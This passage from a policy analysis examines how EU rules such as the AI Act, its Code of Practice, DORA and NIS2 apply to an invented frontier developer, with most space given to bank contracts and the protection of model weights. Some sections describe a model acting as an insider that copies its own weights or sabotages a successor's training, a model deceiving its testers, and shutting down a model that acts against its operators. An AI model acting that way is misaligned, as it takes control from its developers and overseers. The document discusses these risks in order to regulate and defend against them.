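Security policies are easier to combine. Rules on access rights, logging, encryption and patching are much the same for every authority, so Larkfield can write them once and add an index showing which paragraph covers which law's requirements. NIS2 is the natural base because the Commission has adopted detailed technical rules for cloud providers under it. Protecting weights against a well-funded thief takes more than these general rules, so it needs separate text.

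Whether Larkfield can use one supplier check for several laws depends on the supplier. NIS2 covers the security of Larkfield's direct suppliers, the CRA covers components inside its products, and the GDPR covers firms that process personal data on its behalf. One questionnaire could cover all of this for a large data-centre company. It would be useless for a free code library maintained by two volunteers, because Larkfield has no contract with them and must inspect the code instead.

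Larkfield is also a supplier, so once the high-risk duties apply, it will need a written agreement with every company that builds its model into a high-risk system. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and help the company needs to comply. Different customers may well ask for the same facts in different forms.

The reports a developer files after an ordinary break-in overlap heavily. The Commission's staff found that the various cybersecurity and data protection laws require much the same information, including the cause, the impact and the countermeasures, but use different terms and templates. A report about the model's own misbehaviour has no obvious counterpart outside the AI Act.

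Canavese and colleagues compared five EU laws using three cases: a power plant, a drone delivery service and a hospital decision tool. In the power plant, the duties are split between companies. The operator has the NIS2 duties, the AI provider has the high-risk duties, and the equipment makers have the CRA duties. Larkfield provides the model, runs the service and makes the app, so it has to do all the paperwork itself. This makes the duplication easier to see and to remove. The researchers recommend translating the legal requirements into engineering requirements once, at the design stage, which Larkfield can do without any change in the law.

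### What the duplication costs

The staff working document contains the Commission's main estimate of what companies would save on incident reports. The staff used a survey of more than 4,000 organisations by Cloudflare, an internet security company, to estimate that each organisation has an average of 1.18 incidents a year. They assumed that a report takes 12 hours of work at €36.50 an hour, or about €440. For the roughly 160,000 organisations under NIS2, this comes to €83 million a year. The staff then assumed that the proposed single entry point would halve the cost, saving about €41.5 million a year, because most organisations now report the same incident at least twice.

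The staff also ran the calculation with the reports that organisations had filed. ENISA's database contained 1,340 for 2024, which reduces the estimated saving to €294,800 a year, about 140 times less. The staff attribute the gap to under-reporting, which they expect a simpler system to reduce. Under-reporting probably explains part of the gap. But the laws require reports only of incidents above a certain severity, and the calculation does not exclude minor incidents from the survey. The larger figure therefore seems to be based on far more reports than the laws require.

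The portal also seems unlikely to halve the work. The 12 hours include deciding which laws apply and collecting the facts, which a company would still have to do because each law would keep its own requirements. However, the estimated savings may be too low in other respects. The €440 leaves out lawyers and software, and small firms that the Commission consulted put the full cost of a report at between €500 and €35,000. The estimate also excludes savings on GDPR reports in several countries.

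The larger saving works out to about €260 a year, or seven hours of work, for each of the 160,000 organisations. That sum is trivial for Larkfield. Whose hours are saved could matter more, because the staff say that reporting usually falls to the people handling the incident. Nobody appears to have measured how much reporting slows them down, and that figure would be more useful for protecting model weights than the savings in euros.

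For the AI Act, the staff estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million a year, but hardly any of this comes from removing overlap between laws. The largest item, about €223 million, depended on lawmakers lifting companies' duty to ensure AI literacy among their employees. The staff calculated this by multiplying about 222,750 companies that use AI by an assumed €1,000 each. Lawmakers later kept a softer version of the duty, so part of that saving may not occur. Another €68 million to €204 million came from delaying the high-risk rules until standards were ready, an estimate based partly on a survey with 44 responses. None of the items concerns the duties on models with systemic risk, and the staff acknowledged that no reliable calculation of the AI Act's compliance costs existed.

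The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated that the whole package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Four years of the larger saving on incident reports would make up about 3 per cent of that. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* called the estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, and warned that other effects, such as new legal uncertainty, could outweigh the savings.

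### Whether to merge the rules

The European Parliament's industry committee commissioned a study of how the AI Act fits with other digital laws, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025). The study concluded that each law is well targeted and that many of its duties are reasonable on their own, but that when several laws apply to the same company and the same use, the combined requirements are often duplicative, inconsistent or unclear. It found that the AI Act and NIS2 overlap most in incident reporting and supply chain risk. It recommended joint guidance and mutual recognition of assessments first, then modest amendments, and in the long run consolidating the EU's digital laws.

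The diagnosis by Graux and colleagues fits a frontier developer only in part. The committee asked how to keep European AI companies competitive, so the study deals mainly with friction and much less with whether a second law makes anyone safer. It also leaves out DORA. One of its main examples, the double assessment under the GDPR and the AI Act, mostly affects public bodies and others that use high-risk systems. Graux and colleagues also suggest that the burden may fall more heavily on small European firms than on multinationals, which can absorb the cost more easily. Most of the leading model developers are multinationals.

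The trade association DIGITALEUROPE wants to go further. Its *Digital omnibus* (2026) argues that multiple reports divert people from containing an incident and leave authorities with incomplete information they can't use. It proposes one core template for all the laws and one threshold, taken from NIS2, for when an incident is serious enough to report. It also objects that companies relying on CRA compliance still have to go through the AI Act's conformity assessment, and proposes that compliance with either law should be enough.

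The common template seems right, because the reports mostly require the same facts. Letting compliance with either law satisfy both is harder to defend. CRA compliance can reasonably stand in for the cybersecurity part of Article 15, since the CRA's requirements are more detailed. But if AI Act compliance stood in for the CRA, a general requirement to be secure would replace specific duties, such as fixing vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period. And if the proposal extends beyond cybersecurity, a secure hiring app could avoid scrutiny of whether it discriminates. According to Recital 37 of the AI Omnibus, the AI Act's high-risk requirements address bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency, which product laws do not cover.

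Of the proposals, the single threshold is the most doubtful for catastrophic risk. DIGITALEUROPE describes the NIS2 test as severe operational disruption or substantial damage. A model that deceives its testers may cause neither, yet someone outside the company should hear about it early. DIGITALEUROPE would let each law apply the threshold in its own context, which might cover such cases, but companies would then still have to make a separate judgement under each law, and much of the promised simplification would be lost.

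## Rules that reach model developers through banks and other customers

DORA reaches Larkfield mainly through its customers' contracts. Halden, an invented bank in Vienna, builds an assistant on Larkfield's API that answers customers' questions about their accounts and scores loan applications for the bank's staff. Under DORA, Halden is the regulated firm and Larkfield is its supplier of ICT (information and communication technology) services. This category covers any outside company that provides cloud computing, software or data analytics, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, so the dispute over whether an API is a cloud service under NIS2 doesn't affect Larkfield's status under DORA.

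Larkfield could legally refuse the terms DORA requires, but Halden would break the law if it signed a contract without them. A developer that wants banks as customers therefore has to accept the terms, though it may well write them itself. A major cloud company introduced its own DORA terms in 2024, before the law applied, according to *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a seminar held by the financial regulation think tank Eurofi. A mid-sized bank dealing with one of the few frontier developers would probably be given similar standard terms.

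### What the bank must put in the contract

Article 30 of DORA lists the terms, some of which belong in every ICT contract. The rest apply only if the service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with its licence. Halden decides this itself. The question-answering part might not qualify if staff could take over the calls, but the loan scoring probably would if lending stopped without it.

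| Term | Contracts | What Larkfield has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Incident help | All | Help Halden when an incident affects the service, free of charge or at a price agreed in advance |
| Data and locations | All | State where it runs the service and processes data, warn Halden before moving, and return the data if the contract ends |
| Supervisors | All | Cooperate with the authorities that supervise Halden |
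| Termination | All | Accept Halden's right to leave, for example after a serious breach |
| Notice | Critical functions | Report any development that might materially affect its ability to deliver the service |
| Access and audit | Critical functions | Let Halden, its auditors and its supervisor inspect the service and copy documents |
| Testing | Critical functions | Test its contingency plans and take part in Halden's security tests |
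| Exit | Critical functions | Keep the service running for an adequate period while Halden moves elsewhere |

Halden's "unrestricted" audit right is tied to the service it buys. An auditor could ask how Larkfield protects the servers that run the flagship, but would have much weaker grounds for asking about the training cluster or an unreleased model. If an inspection would affect Larkfield's other customers, the two companies can agree on other forms of assurance. Halden can also use certificates or share an audit with other banks, though it can't rely on certificates alone indefinitely.

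Larkfield's notice duty has a similar limit. If thieves copied the flagship's weights and left everything running, Larkfield could still deliver the service, so it might not have to tell Halden. Halden has some reason to ask for a broader clause, because thieves who reached the servers holding the weights might also have read its customers' data.

Of the terms in the table, testing comes closest to protecting the weights. DORA requires certain banks to let ethical hackers attack their live systems at least once every three years, using the methods of real attackers. About 80 banking groups had been notified of this duty by March 2026, according to Eurofi. If Halden is one of them and its test includes the assistant, Larkfield has to take part. Larkfield can arrange one pooled test for several banks if separate tests might disturb its other customers. But the tests are built around the bank's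 functions, so the hackers would try to stop Halden's lending or read its files and might never try to copy the model.

Halden must also examine Larkfield before signing. On 31 July 2026 the three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate the supervision of banking, insurance and securities markets, issued a statement on frontier models. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that the statement creates no new duties for suppliers, but predicts that banks will ask them more detailed questions on matters such as the governance of model development, the model's limitations and the subcontractors behind it. Larkfield will already have answered some of these, because the AI Act requires it to give companies that build on its models documentation of what the models can and cannot do.

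### Becoming a critical supplier

The supervisory authorities can also oversee a supplier directly once they designate it as critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the procedure for the first list. The authorities collected the registers in which financial firms record their ICT contracts, then assessed each supplier's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers judged critical could object in writing before the final decision.

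DORA also counts dependence through subcontractors. A developer could therefore meet the criteria with few banking contracts of its own if banks use its models mainly through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud.

The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, none of them a dedicated AI developer. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all host frontier models. Google comes closest to an exception, because Google Cloud also sells access to Google's own Gemini models.

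The list may well grow to include specialist AI developers. Officials said at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that these companies were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining, but gave no timetable. Suppliers can volunteer for designation, as PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* explains. They may do so for commercial reasons. At the Eurofi seminar, a speaker from a cloud company called designation an opportunity to strengthen trust.

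If Larkfield were designated, one of the three authorities would become its lead overseer and could demand documents, inspect its premises and recommend changes. A designated company from outside the EU must also set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, or financial firms must stop using it. A company that does not cooperate can be fined up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. If Larkfield took in €50 million a day, it could owe at most €500,000 a day, or about €91 million in total.

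If a company rejects a recommendation, those fines do not apply, but the overseer can make the refusal public. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or stop using the service. The threat of such an order is probably more serious for a large developer than the fines.

The regime's capacity is modest so far. According to PayTechLaw, the authorities are starting with about 30 supervisors for the 19 companies, although national authorities add people to the examination teams. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators could have limited control over cloud providers even though some EU subsidiaries are on the list.

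The position in Britain is similar. In July 2026 the UK designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. None of the four is a dedicated AI developer.

Until the EU designates a model developer, its supervisors can oversee the security of Larkfield's weights only indirectly. If Larkfield rents servers from Amazon, supervisors who examine Amazon's data centres to protect banks may also improve the security of the weights stored there. Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm, points to a second route through checks on how designated companies manage their subcontractors, which would matter when a cloud company resells Larkfield's model.

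### What a bank's existing governance counts for

Scoring people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use under the AI Act. If Halden builds the scoring system and uses it under its own name, the bank is both provider and deployer, and must meet both sets of duties from 2 December 2027. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, noted that the postponement of these duties did not extend to chatbot transparency. Since August 2026, banks have had to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot.

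Banks already follow detailed EU rules on internal governance, and complying with them also meets some of the AI Act's requirements. Under Article 17(4), a financial institution that complies with those rules counts as having most of the quality management system that the Act requires of providers. It must still have a system for managing the AI's risks, monitoring after launch and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. Under Article 26(5), a financial institution that deploys a high-risk system counts as fulfilling its duty to monitor the system if it complies with the governance rules. Banks can also keep the technical documentation and logs with the records that financial law already requires.

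This seems sensible, because Parliament and the Council left out of it the parts where AI differs most from a bank's other software. It does not help Larkfield, which is not a financial institution.

### Power grids, hospitals and medical devices

NIS2 is much less strict about suppliers than DORA is. Article 21 requires a grid operator or a hospital within its scope to manage the security of its direct suppliers, taking account of each supplier's weaknesses and how securely it develops its products. NIS2 has no list of compulsory contract terms and does not provide for direct EU oversight of suppliers. A hospital that buys a writing assistant from Larkfield may ask only for a completed questionnaire and a certificate. A separate EU code for cross-border power flows sets more detailed supply-chain requirements for large electricity companies.

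National authorities, the Commission and ENISA can also jointly assess the risks of a whole supply chain, and operators must then take the results into account. Such an assessment could in principle cover frontier models. It might be more useful than hundreds of customer questionnaires, because a single hospital cannot judge whether a developer would withstand an attack by a state's intelligence service.

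Whether the medical device rules apply depends on the purpose that the manufacturer declares. If a start-up uses the flagship to build and sell software that suggests diagnoses, the start-up is the manufacturer and Larkfield is only a supplier, unless Larkfield advertises a medical purpose for the model itself. The manufacturer must control its suppliers as part of its quality system, and the independent bodies that certify many devices can inspect suppliers without warning where appropriate. The CRA does not apply to products under the medical device rules, so these rules are the main source of security duties for the device.

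Larkfield would probably notice the effect most when it updates the model. A change that could affect the device's safety or performance may need fresh approval, so the start-up will want a fixed version and long notice of any change. Larkfield might then have to keep an old model running, with its weights on live servers, well after other customers have switched to a newer one.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes vehicle and aviation rules.

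### Models that fail without going offline

Most of these rules are meant to keep services running. DORA's first annual incident report attributed a third of ICT failures to third parties (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). In October 2026 the EU's banking regulator issued guidelines for large banks on what to do when an important IT provider has an outage (Hodge, *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms*, 2026).

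Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that this approach misses the way AI usually fails. In Shelby's view, DORA clearly covers AI systems, but the usual tests check for outages, and a model can become steadily less accurate while still answering on time. In one of Shelby's examples, a bank starts lending to a new group of customers and its scoring model misjudges more and more of them. No alarm goes off because the model still processes every application promptly.

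Shelby is also concerned that many firms depend on the same few developers, so one faulty model could harm all of them at once. No single bank can see this shared dependence from its own records. Shelby also warns about backup plans that would not work in practice, such as a manual process whose staff have left. Shelby proposes sorting each use of AI by how critical it is and how easily the firm could replace it, setting limits for wrong answers as well as for downtime, and rehearsing the backup plans.

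The European Supervisory Authorities have not answered Shelby directly. Their July statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), calls DORA and the AI Act a "solid foundation" for dealing with the risks of highly capable models. But it is a weak reply to Shelby because it deals mainly with attackers who use AI to find and exploit weaknesses, and hardly at all with a supplier's model that gets worse.

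DORA's own text provides a better one. Its definition of a critical or important function covers defective performance as well as interruption, and Article 30 requires precise targets for service quality. Halden could set an accuracy target and check it every week on loan files whose correct outcome it knows. Shelby recommends much the same, but concedes that monitoring is harder when a bank uses the model through an outside company's interface and the model may change without notice. A DORA incident, however, has to compromise the security of networks or information systems, which slow drift would not normally do. Shelby therefore seems right about incident reports but less so about contracts, where banks already have the tools if they use them.

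### Theft, dangerous capabilities and switching a model off

The rules on customers improve weight security somewhat, mainly for the copies that serve regulated firms. When a critical function is involved, Halden must consider whether Larkfield uses the most up-to-date and highest-quality security standards. This may push a careless developer to improve, but a thief can still target the least protected copy.

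These rules do almost nothing about dangerous capabilities. Whether the flagship can help someone design a pathogen has no bearing on Halden's loans, so the bank has little reason to ask. When banks do ask about a model's limitations, they will mostly want to know how reliable it is. Supervisors respond to the threat of AI-enabled attacks by strengthening banks' defences, which is useful, but DORA gives the authorities no power to make a developer restrict what its model can do.

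Exit plans and rehearsed fallbacks also make it more feasible to shut a model down after a loss of control. If a model starts acting against its operators' instructions, someone may have to switch it off quickly, which is much harder if payments or hospital care depend on it. Shelby's warning about fallbacks that exist only on paper therefore matters beyond finance, because a country whose banks cannot work without one model will hesitate to turn it off.

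DORA's exit term could also slow a shutdown. Larkfield has to keep serving Halden while the bank moves to another supplier, but a dangerous model may have to go offline within the hour. The contract would not excuse Larkfield from obeying a Commission order to withdraw the model, but it might make the company slower to act on its own. Larkfield could reserve the right to switch customers to an older, safer model in an emergency, which would probably satisfy Article 30 because the service would continue. Halden would have to check in advance that its loan scoring also works on the older model.

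## What the laws require for the security of model weights

Bank contracts protect Larkfield's weights only where a copy serves a regulated customer, but one duty in EU law applies wherever the model is stored. Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act doesn't define "adequate", specify which attackers to defend against or list any measures.

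Recital 115 of the AI Act gives some guidance on protecting models against leakage, theft and circumvention of their safety measures. It suggests written policies, established technical solutions, and controls on digital and physical access, suited to the circumstances and risks. In the European Commission's online text, protection should cover the model's entire lifecycle, but only "if appropriate".

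Because the duty is vague, the required level of protection can rise as attacks improve without any change in the law. But the vagueness also leaves both developers and the AI Office uncertain about what complies. A theft would not by itself prove a violation, since a determined thief can beat adequate protection. A careless company that has never been robbed may already be breaking the law, but the AI Office would have to find that out and then argue over whether the company's protection was adequate.

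### The attackers a developer chooses to stop

The Code of Practice is more specific. In Commitment 6, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise enough protection to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release "acceptable". The protection must cover the entire model lifecycle, without the recital's qualifier "if appropriate".

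Under Measure 6.1, each signatory writes a Security Goal that specifies the attackers its defences should stop. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders and "other expected threat actors". The goal must also take account of the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models.

The measure does not mention intelligence services. They could come under "other expected threat actors", and a developer whose model finds software flaws by itself could hardly claim that no government would want it. But Larkfield writes its own security goal. Naming a foreign intelligence service would commit it to a defence that it may be unable to provide, while naming only criminals and disgruntled staff would let it meet its goal and still lose the model to a state.

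Leaving states out is a serious omission for catastrophic risk, because a government with its own data centres has the hardware to run a stolen model. There are arguments for leaving them out, however. A company probably can't hold off a large intelligence service without help from its own government, and a goal that nobody could meet might have put developers off signing.

The word "acceptable" limits a developer's freedom somewhat. A signatory that plans only for attacks by criminals must still justify to the AI Office why the remaining risk of theft is acceptable, though it does so using risk tiers it defined itself.

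### Following a theft through the listed measures

Appendix 4 of the code lists 25 security objectives, each with a default measure. A signatory can replace a default with another measure that achieves the same objective if it explains the change to the AI Office. Some measures specifically protect "unreleased" weights. The term presumably means weights that nobody can download, since the commitment lasts until the developer publishes or securely deletes them. Larkfield's flagship model would then count as unreleased even though the public uses it every day.

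A criminal group trying to steal the two terabytes of weights for a developer's flagship model might start with a fake email to an engineer. The default safeguards at this stage are standard security practice, such as email filters, multi-factor login, prompt software updates, rules on memory sticks and a network that checks every device. They would stop many attackers, and they protect payroll files as much as weights.

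Once inside, the group has to find a copy of the weights. Training leaves many copies, including snapshots saved along the way, compressed versions that need fewer computing resources to run, and copies made for experiments. Because a company can't guard a copy it has forgotten, the code requires a secure register of every device and location that holds weights. It also requires alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage.

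The code requires at least 256-bit encryption for weights in storage and in transit, with the keys held in a dedicated security chip, so that a copy is useless without its key. Servers may decrypt the weights only into non-persistent memory. An intruder who controls the server may still be able to read them there, because a chip normally needs unencrypted weights to run the model. Confidential computing reduces this risk. The hardware isolates the part of the machine that uses the weights, and proves which software that part is running before it receives the key. The code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate".

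Next, the group needs an account or a program with access to the weights. Larkfield must authorise only the people and software that need access, and recheck those authorisations at least every six months. Six months is long enough that an engineer who changes teams in January could keep access until July. A security team, an automated tool or both must also review the software that connects to the weights.

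A cap on outgoing data makes the file's size an obstacle to theft. Sending two terabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes about four and a half hours. But if Larkfield sends ten million text answers a day at two kilobytes each, its normal traffic is only 20 gigabytes a day. With a cap at that level, copying the file would take at least 100 days, even if the thieves used the whole allowance and no customer got an answer. The code mentions output limits as one way to harden the interfaces that can reach the weights, but gives no figure. A service that also sends video would need a much looser cap.

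Insiders can bypass several of these steps, so the code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights, and for training in recognising insider threats. Periodic integrity tests check whether these precautions work.

The code also treats models as possible insider threats, because a model might copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage the training of its successor. The default protection against copying is a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine. To guard against sabotage, signatories check training data for signs of tampering. Larkfield's strongest model is hard to sandbox because staff use it to write the company's code, which requires access to much of what a sandbox would block. Each permission they add to make the model more useful weakens the sandbox.

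Finally, monitoring software and a security team should notice the intrusion and respond. They are much more likely to succeed if the earlier measures slow the theft, because a team has far more time to notice a theft that takes 100 days than one that takes an afternoon.

### When the protection must be in place

Signatories may introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. This is reasonable because a model early in training is worth little to a thief. It works less well for measures that take a long time to put in place. A company can require multi-factor login quickly, but confidential computing may need different chips, which the company can't install in the last week of training.

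The code partly deals with this through the Safety and Security Framework, which describes how a signatory manages systemic risk. The framework must outline the security needed at each risk tier and estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. A developer that expects to reach the next tier in nine months is therefore also disclosing that it has nine months to build the defences for that tier.

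Signatories must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. Because Larkfield has up to two weeks to notify the Commission, the framework is due at most six weeks after Larkfield learns that a model will cross the computing threshold. That deadline may well fall during training.

A signatory gives the details in its Model Report, which it must send to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report must state the Security Goal, describe every security measure and explain how the measures meet the goal. The AI Office receives it without redactions, except where national security laws require them. For its most capable models, a signatory normally sends an update at least every six months. A near miss, such as a theft that almost succeeded, can also require an update if it undermines the signatory's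 case that the risk is acceptable.

The code also lets a signatory submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. Until then, an interim report is enough, and it doesn't have to include the section on security. The AI Office might therefore not learn how Larkfield guards a new model until three weeks after its release. The delay adds little to a check that already comes late, since the weights may have been on Larkfield's servers for months before the release.

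### Weaker models and published weights

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. The exemption also reduces the burden on smaller developers. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the rules on systemic risk would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

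The security exemption does not explain how to judge a model that is worse than the best open model at most tasks but better at virology. Elsewhere, the code requires signatories to compare a new model with an older one on general benchmarks and on benchmarks for the specific risk, with a safety margin, before treating the new model as no riskier. The exemption has no such test. Readers are meant to interpret the code in light of its purpose, which would be a reason not to exempt the virology model, but the developer is the first to judge whether the exemption applies.

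The exemption also makes each developer's obligations depend on what others publish. If a competitor released a stronger open-weight model, the commitment would immediately stop covering Larkfield's older models, including any that it keeps running for a medical device maker. The wording doesn't require the publication to be lawful, so if thieves posted a leading model online, the code would no longer require protection for any weaker one. That follows from the exemption's logic, but one company's security failure could lower the standard for much of the industry.

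Unlike the code, Article 55(1)(d) does not exempt models that are less capable than one whose weights are already public, although the "adequate" protection it requires for them is presumably minimal. The code's security commitment also stops applying to a model once its developer publishes the weights. The code covers the decision to publish in its safety provisions, which list initially withholding the weights as one possible precaution.

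### What the cybersecurity laws add

NIS2, the CRA and DORA contain no security measures specific to model weights, but their general rules can still make the weights harder to steal.

| Control | Code of Practice | Nearest duty in the cybersecurity laws | Effect on copying weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and encryption | Multi-factor login, 256-bit encryption, keys in secure hardware | General rules under NIS2 and the CRA | Slows a thief at most stages |
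| Software updates | Regular updates and patches | NIS2; fixes throughout the support period under the CRA | Closes common ways in |
| Register of copies, limits on output | Listed as defaults | None specific to weights | Directly hinders copying |
| Protection while the model runs | Confidential computing, "as appropriate" | None specific to weights | Directly hinders copying |
| Staff | Background checks, training, integrity tests | Staff training under NIS2 | Hinders insiders |
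| Suppliers | No separate objective | NIS2 for direct suppliers, the CRA for components | Closes a way in that the code barely covers |
| Corrupted training data | Checks for tampering | Risk assessments under the CRA | None; reduces sabotage |
| Backups and continuity | No objective | NIS2; contingency plans under DORA contracts | None; each backup of the weights is another copy to guard |
| Simulated attacks | Frequent, "as appropriate" | Tests for certain banks under DORA | Depends on whether the testers try for the weights |

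The suppliers row is the clearest case of a second law adding protection. Larkfield could follow every default in Appendix 4, and a thief could still get in through a tampered software library or a maintenance firm's login. The code's contractor checks and software reviews would catch some of these attacks, and the supplier checks under NIS2 and the CRA could catch more.

Of the three laws, NIS2 could do the most to protect model weights because it is the only one that might cover the training cluster. However, it is also the law whose application to model developers is least certain.

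The backups row shows how duties can conflict. Continuity rules encourage a company to keep copies, in several places, of whatever its service needs. This is sensible for a customer database, but every extra copy of the weights is another target, and a company that treats weights like any other file may end up with more copies than it can guard well. Keeping a register of copies and encrypting them properly reduces this problem but does not remove it.

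### Hosts and partners

Many developers rent computing power. If Larkfield keeps the flagship on a cloud company's servers, that company's staff control the building and much of the equipment. Commitment 6 still requires Larkfield to restrict physical access to the data centres that hold its weights and to include these copies in its register. It can meet these duties only through its contract with the host.

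A small developer may not be able to set terms for a large cloud company, so confidential computing matters more in the cloud than in Larkfield's own buildings. If the hardware protects the weights while they are in use, Larkfield doesn't have to trust every technician who can log in to the machine, though it still has to trust the chip's design. The same issue arises with partners that sell the flagship model through their own platforms, if they hold a copy of the weights.

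NIS2 is more likely to help here. Whether or not the directive covers Larkfield itself, Larkfield's cloud host must secure its systems if the directive applies to the host. However, the host's security team will be thinking of thousands of customers, and the weights are only one customer's files.

### Models that nobody has released

The legal duty is weakest for unreleased models, which are the most worth stealing. In a commentary on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Zhang Ying interprets the AI Act as not covering a model until it goes on sale. Zhang contrasts this with Illinois, whose AI safety law explicitly lists development among its triggers, though the main disclosure duties in the American state laws still start at deployment.

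Timing matters more for theft than for most other risks. A developer can test a model's behaviour just before release and still fix the problems it finds, but good security on release day is too late if someone copied the weights two months earlier.

Commitment 6 goes further by requiring a signatory's framework to take account of the models it is developing or using as well as those it sells. But if Article 55 doesn't apply to a model that Larkfield never intends to sell, the AI Office probably couldn't penalise the company for guarding it badly. The strongest model may still be protected indirectly if it sits on the same network as the flagship, because the same login rules, monitoring and building security would cover both. A developer that moved its research models to a separate cluster would lose this indirect protection.

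### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy part of a model without access to the weights, by sending the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. This method is called distillation. The register, the encryption and the sealed hardware would not prevent it, even if they worked perfectly.

It's unclear whether the law counts training a rival model on another model's outputs as theft. Recital 115 refers to "model theft" and "unauthorised access", which could cover a customer who does this in breach of the terms of service. But nearly all the model-specific measures in Appendix 4 protect the weights. Limiting output would slow the copying, although a competitor could spread its questions over many accounts.

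For catastrophic risk, a competitor training a copy on a flagship model's answers seems less serious than the loss of the weights, because the competitor gets only the answers the model gives. If the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the copy won't learn it from those answers, but a thief with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The difference is smaller for skills such as programming, which the model provides to everyone and which also help with hacking.

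### Who checks the defences

Without a standard or certificate for weight security, the AI Office depends on developers' own accounts and on what it can investigate itself. The code requires less outside scrutiny of a model's security against theft than of its dangerous abilities. It requires outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which the developer decides, whereas independent outsiders must test what a model can do, with limited exceptions.

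This may be because a security reviewer learns where the defences are weak, and its report would be useful to steal. But the same concern applies to evaluators with deep access to a model, and in their case the code asks developers to secure the access. A similar approach could work for security reviews.

When a developer commissions a review, the Model Report must include it as far as confidentiality allows, and the reviewer keeps control over publication. The report must also explain how far the measures match international standards or other guidance. The code's only example is a report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research organisation, which signatories don't have to follow.

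As a result, two signatories could both comply while preparing for very different attackers. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) describes a wider version of this problem, arguing that the AI Office enforces against definitions that providers partly supply and that it cannot easily compare. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal the choices behind safety claims without dictating them.

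Developers could state their security goals by marking, on a standard list of attackers, those they expect to stop. The AI Office, which already receives the full reports, could collect the answers confidentially, because publishing them would help thieves choose targets. A common list would take developers very little work, and without one the office has to compare goals written in 20 different ways.

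### The first information requests

The AI Office asked about theft within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

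Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked whether developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models, and above all how they prevent people or AI from stealing them. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how developers monitor the use of released models. The question about theft by AI suggests that the office takes seriously the code's concern about models acting as insiders.

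The reports differ on how many companies had to answer the security questions. Euractiv linked a figure of more than 30 companies to copyright and wrote that only some developers of the most advanced models had received the security questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a spokesman's figure of more than 30 for requests about safety, security and training together. Both would be right if more than 30 companies received requests in total and only the leading developers had to answer the Article 55 questions, which would also fit Mätzler's account.

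The Commission has not published the list of recipients. Virkkunen said that some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. According to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, the Commission at first would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. In October, Virkkunen spoke publicly about requests on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the two companies had volunteered documents but the office found them insufficient. These may be the same requests as those in August, since the topics match.

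The answers do not appear to be public. A company that ignores a first request can receive a second, and can be fined if it still does not reply. The public knows more about what developers say about themselves. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI described in July how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. Because each signatory writes its own Security Goal, outsiders can't tell which attackers a company could stop just from its statement that it follows the code.

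On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Those powers may work against a developer whose model misbehaves, but they would not affect a stolen copy on a thief's servers. For weight security, the questions sent in August therefore matter more than the threat of a recall.

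## Which events must be reported

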